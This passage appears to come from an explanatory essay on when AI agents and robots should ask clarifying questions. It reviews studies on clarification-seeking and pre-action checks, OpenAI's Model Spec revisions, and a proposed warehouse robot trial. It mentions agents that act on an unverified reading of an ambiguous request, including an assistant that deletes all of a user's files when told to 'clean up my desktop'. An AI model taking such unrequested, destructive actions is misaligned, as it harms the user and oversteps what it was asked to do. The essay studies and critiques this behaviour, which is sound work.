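The drone's developer asked whether any flat, open ground would do, and the manager answered "yes, as long as it's safe". She would have said this whether she meant safe for people or safe for the drone, so the developer gained no information about which she meant. Asking "Safe for people or for the drone?" would gain the full amount. The gain is smaller if the answer is unreliable. If the two readings are equally likely and the person answers correctly 80 per cent of the time, it is 0.28 bits instead of 1. Reliability matters for systems such as Waymo's, which asked a question about a school bus and got a wrong answer.

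Information gain doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be. In the last row, it is 0.08 bits whether a mistake would waste an afternoon or injure a child, so an agent needs both calculations. Both also depend on p, which is badly wrong in semantic collapse. An agent that gives its own reading a probability of 1 will conclude that asking a question has no value.

Deng and colleagues trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of other agents, rewarding it when an answer made the user's true goal look more probable. In simulated retail and airline customer service, it raised the average success rate of five agents from 23.6 to 27.3 per cent and added only 0.3 steps per task. A larger model without this training asked twice as many questions and slightly lowered the success rate. No questioner could have helped much, because the agents failed most tasks for reasons other than unclear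 instructions. One agent completed 15 per cent of tasks with vague instructions and only 18 per cent with complete ones. The training also relied on knowing each user's true goal, which real users may not have fully formed.

A simpler method, from *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026), needs no training. Before acting, the agent rates its confidence in the action and its doubt about the request. An agent can be unsure because the task is hard or because the user left something out, and asking the user helps mainly in the second case. If the agent's doubt about the request reaches 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, it must ask. Matsnev tested five models on shopping tasks and text-based household tasks, with half of each deliberately left incomplete (for example, "put a mug somewhere").

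The method beat two earlier ones in most comparisons, but the results depended heavily on the threshold and the task. GPT-5.1 asked questions for 48 per cent of the incomplete household tasks and rarely for complete ones. When Matsnev raised the threshold to 0.75, it asked questions for only 4 per cent of the incomplete ones. In the shopping tasks, it asked questions for 10 per cent of the incomplete requests, and most of its questions were about complete requests. A fixed threshold also ignores how much harm a mistake would do, so it is the same for misplacing a mug as for misplacing a dose of morphine. Under the rule above, the agent would ask whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds c/L.

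She and colleagues put a separate check between the agent and its tools. Before each action, a model looks for evidence in the user's request and the earlier steps that the tool and settings are right and that the agent's reading of the request is the only reasonable one. Averaged over 11 models, the check missed 2 per cent of unjustified actions in one collection and 19 per cent in another. When the researchers just asked the models to judge each action, the models missed 44 and 32 per cent. These figures include plain errors, such as sending money instead of requesting it, so they don't show how well the check catches cases where the agent picks one of several reasonable readings without asking. The advantage of this approach is that the user can be asked even when the agent hasn't detected any uncertainty.

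### What OpenAI wants its models to do

The makers of the tested models have since released newer ones, so the percentages can't be assumed to describe today's agents. The latest OpenAI and Anthropic models in the studies were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Better coding alone may not have fixed the problem, since GPT-5 wrote much better programs than GPT-4o in Fang and colleagues' test but was no better at asking the right questions. Training aimed at the problem might do more.

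OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document revised on 29 October 2026, describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models have to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions, so that they can use judgement in situations the instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that "faithfulness to human intent" is the foundation of the new version. Users direct the model's work within limits set by application developers, who work within limits set by OpenAI. A new subsection explains how models should use earlier conversations, stored memories and other context to work out what somebody wants.

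With more context, a model should need to ask users fewer questions. For example, if it has a record of how a user likes lists sorted, it doesn't need to ask again. But context can also make a model more confident in a wrong guess, and the user may not realise that an old conversation influenced that guess.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec illustrated the danger of a wrong guess with a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files (OpenAI, 2025). It instructed models to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". That phrase is vague in the same way as "appropriate levels of human judgment", and it leaves the hardest part of the decision to the model. Examples could make it more definite, but in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) complains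 that many of the new examples have obvious answers and do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases. He considers the new Model Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

OpenAI also acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully follow the revised Model Spec, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026). The Model Spec is a set of requirements written in ordinary language, and OpenAI still has to find training methods that make models follow them.

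### From programs to machines

A robot that takes its instructions through a language model could, like the model, settle on one reading of an unclear instruction. The rates in these studies are a poor guide to how often that would happen. Even between two kinds of text-only task, shopping and housework, the share of incomplete requests that GPT-5.1 questioned differed by a factor of more than four.

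Physical work also changes what counts as unclear. She and colleagues point out that a request can be complete in one context and incomplete in another. "Take this pallet to the door" is clear in a hall with one door, but in a hall with two, the robot has to see the second door to know that it should ask which one. A camera fault can therefore hide an ambiguity from a model that would have handled the same scene correctly if it had been described in writing.

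The values in the rule for asking also change for robots. The harm from a mistake, L, is often far larger, because a programmer can usually correct a wrong program and run it again, but nobody can undo a collision. The downside of asking, c, can be larger too, because the robot may have to wait in an awkward place. Waymo's car stood in the road while it waited for an answer about the school bus, and a drone with four minutes of battery left may not be able to wait at all. A robot may therefore need a safe way to pause before even a good question is much use.

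A direct test would have about ten models take turns controlling the same robot in a mock warehouse. Each model would receive 200 spoken instructions. Each sentence would be used equally often in surroundings that make it clear and in surroundings that don't, so no model could succeed by reacting to the wording alone. With 100 unclear cases per model, the measured share in which it asks a question would be accurate to within about ten percentage points. The researchers would also record needless questions, wrong actions, near misses and time lost. Forklift drivers would do the same tasks to show how often a competent person asks.

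The trial would also test the models on written descriptions of the same 200 situations. If the models that ask well in the written test also ask well on the warehouse floor, buyers could compare models with cheap written tests. The trial should include pickers who are in the aisle but give no instructions, because asking the warehouse manager which door he meant will not reveal that somebody is crouching in front of it.
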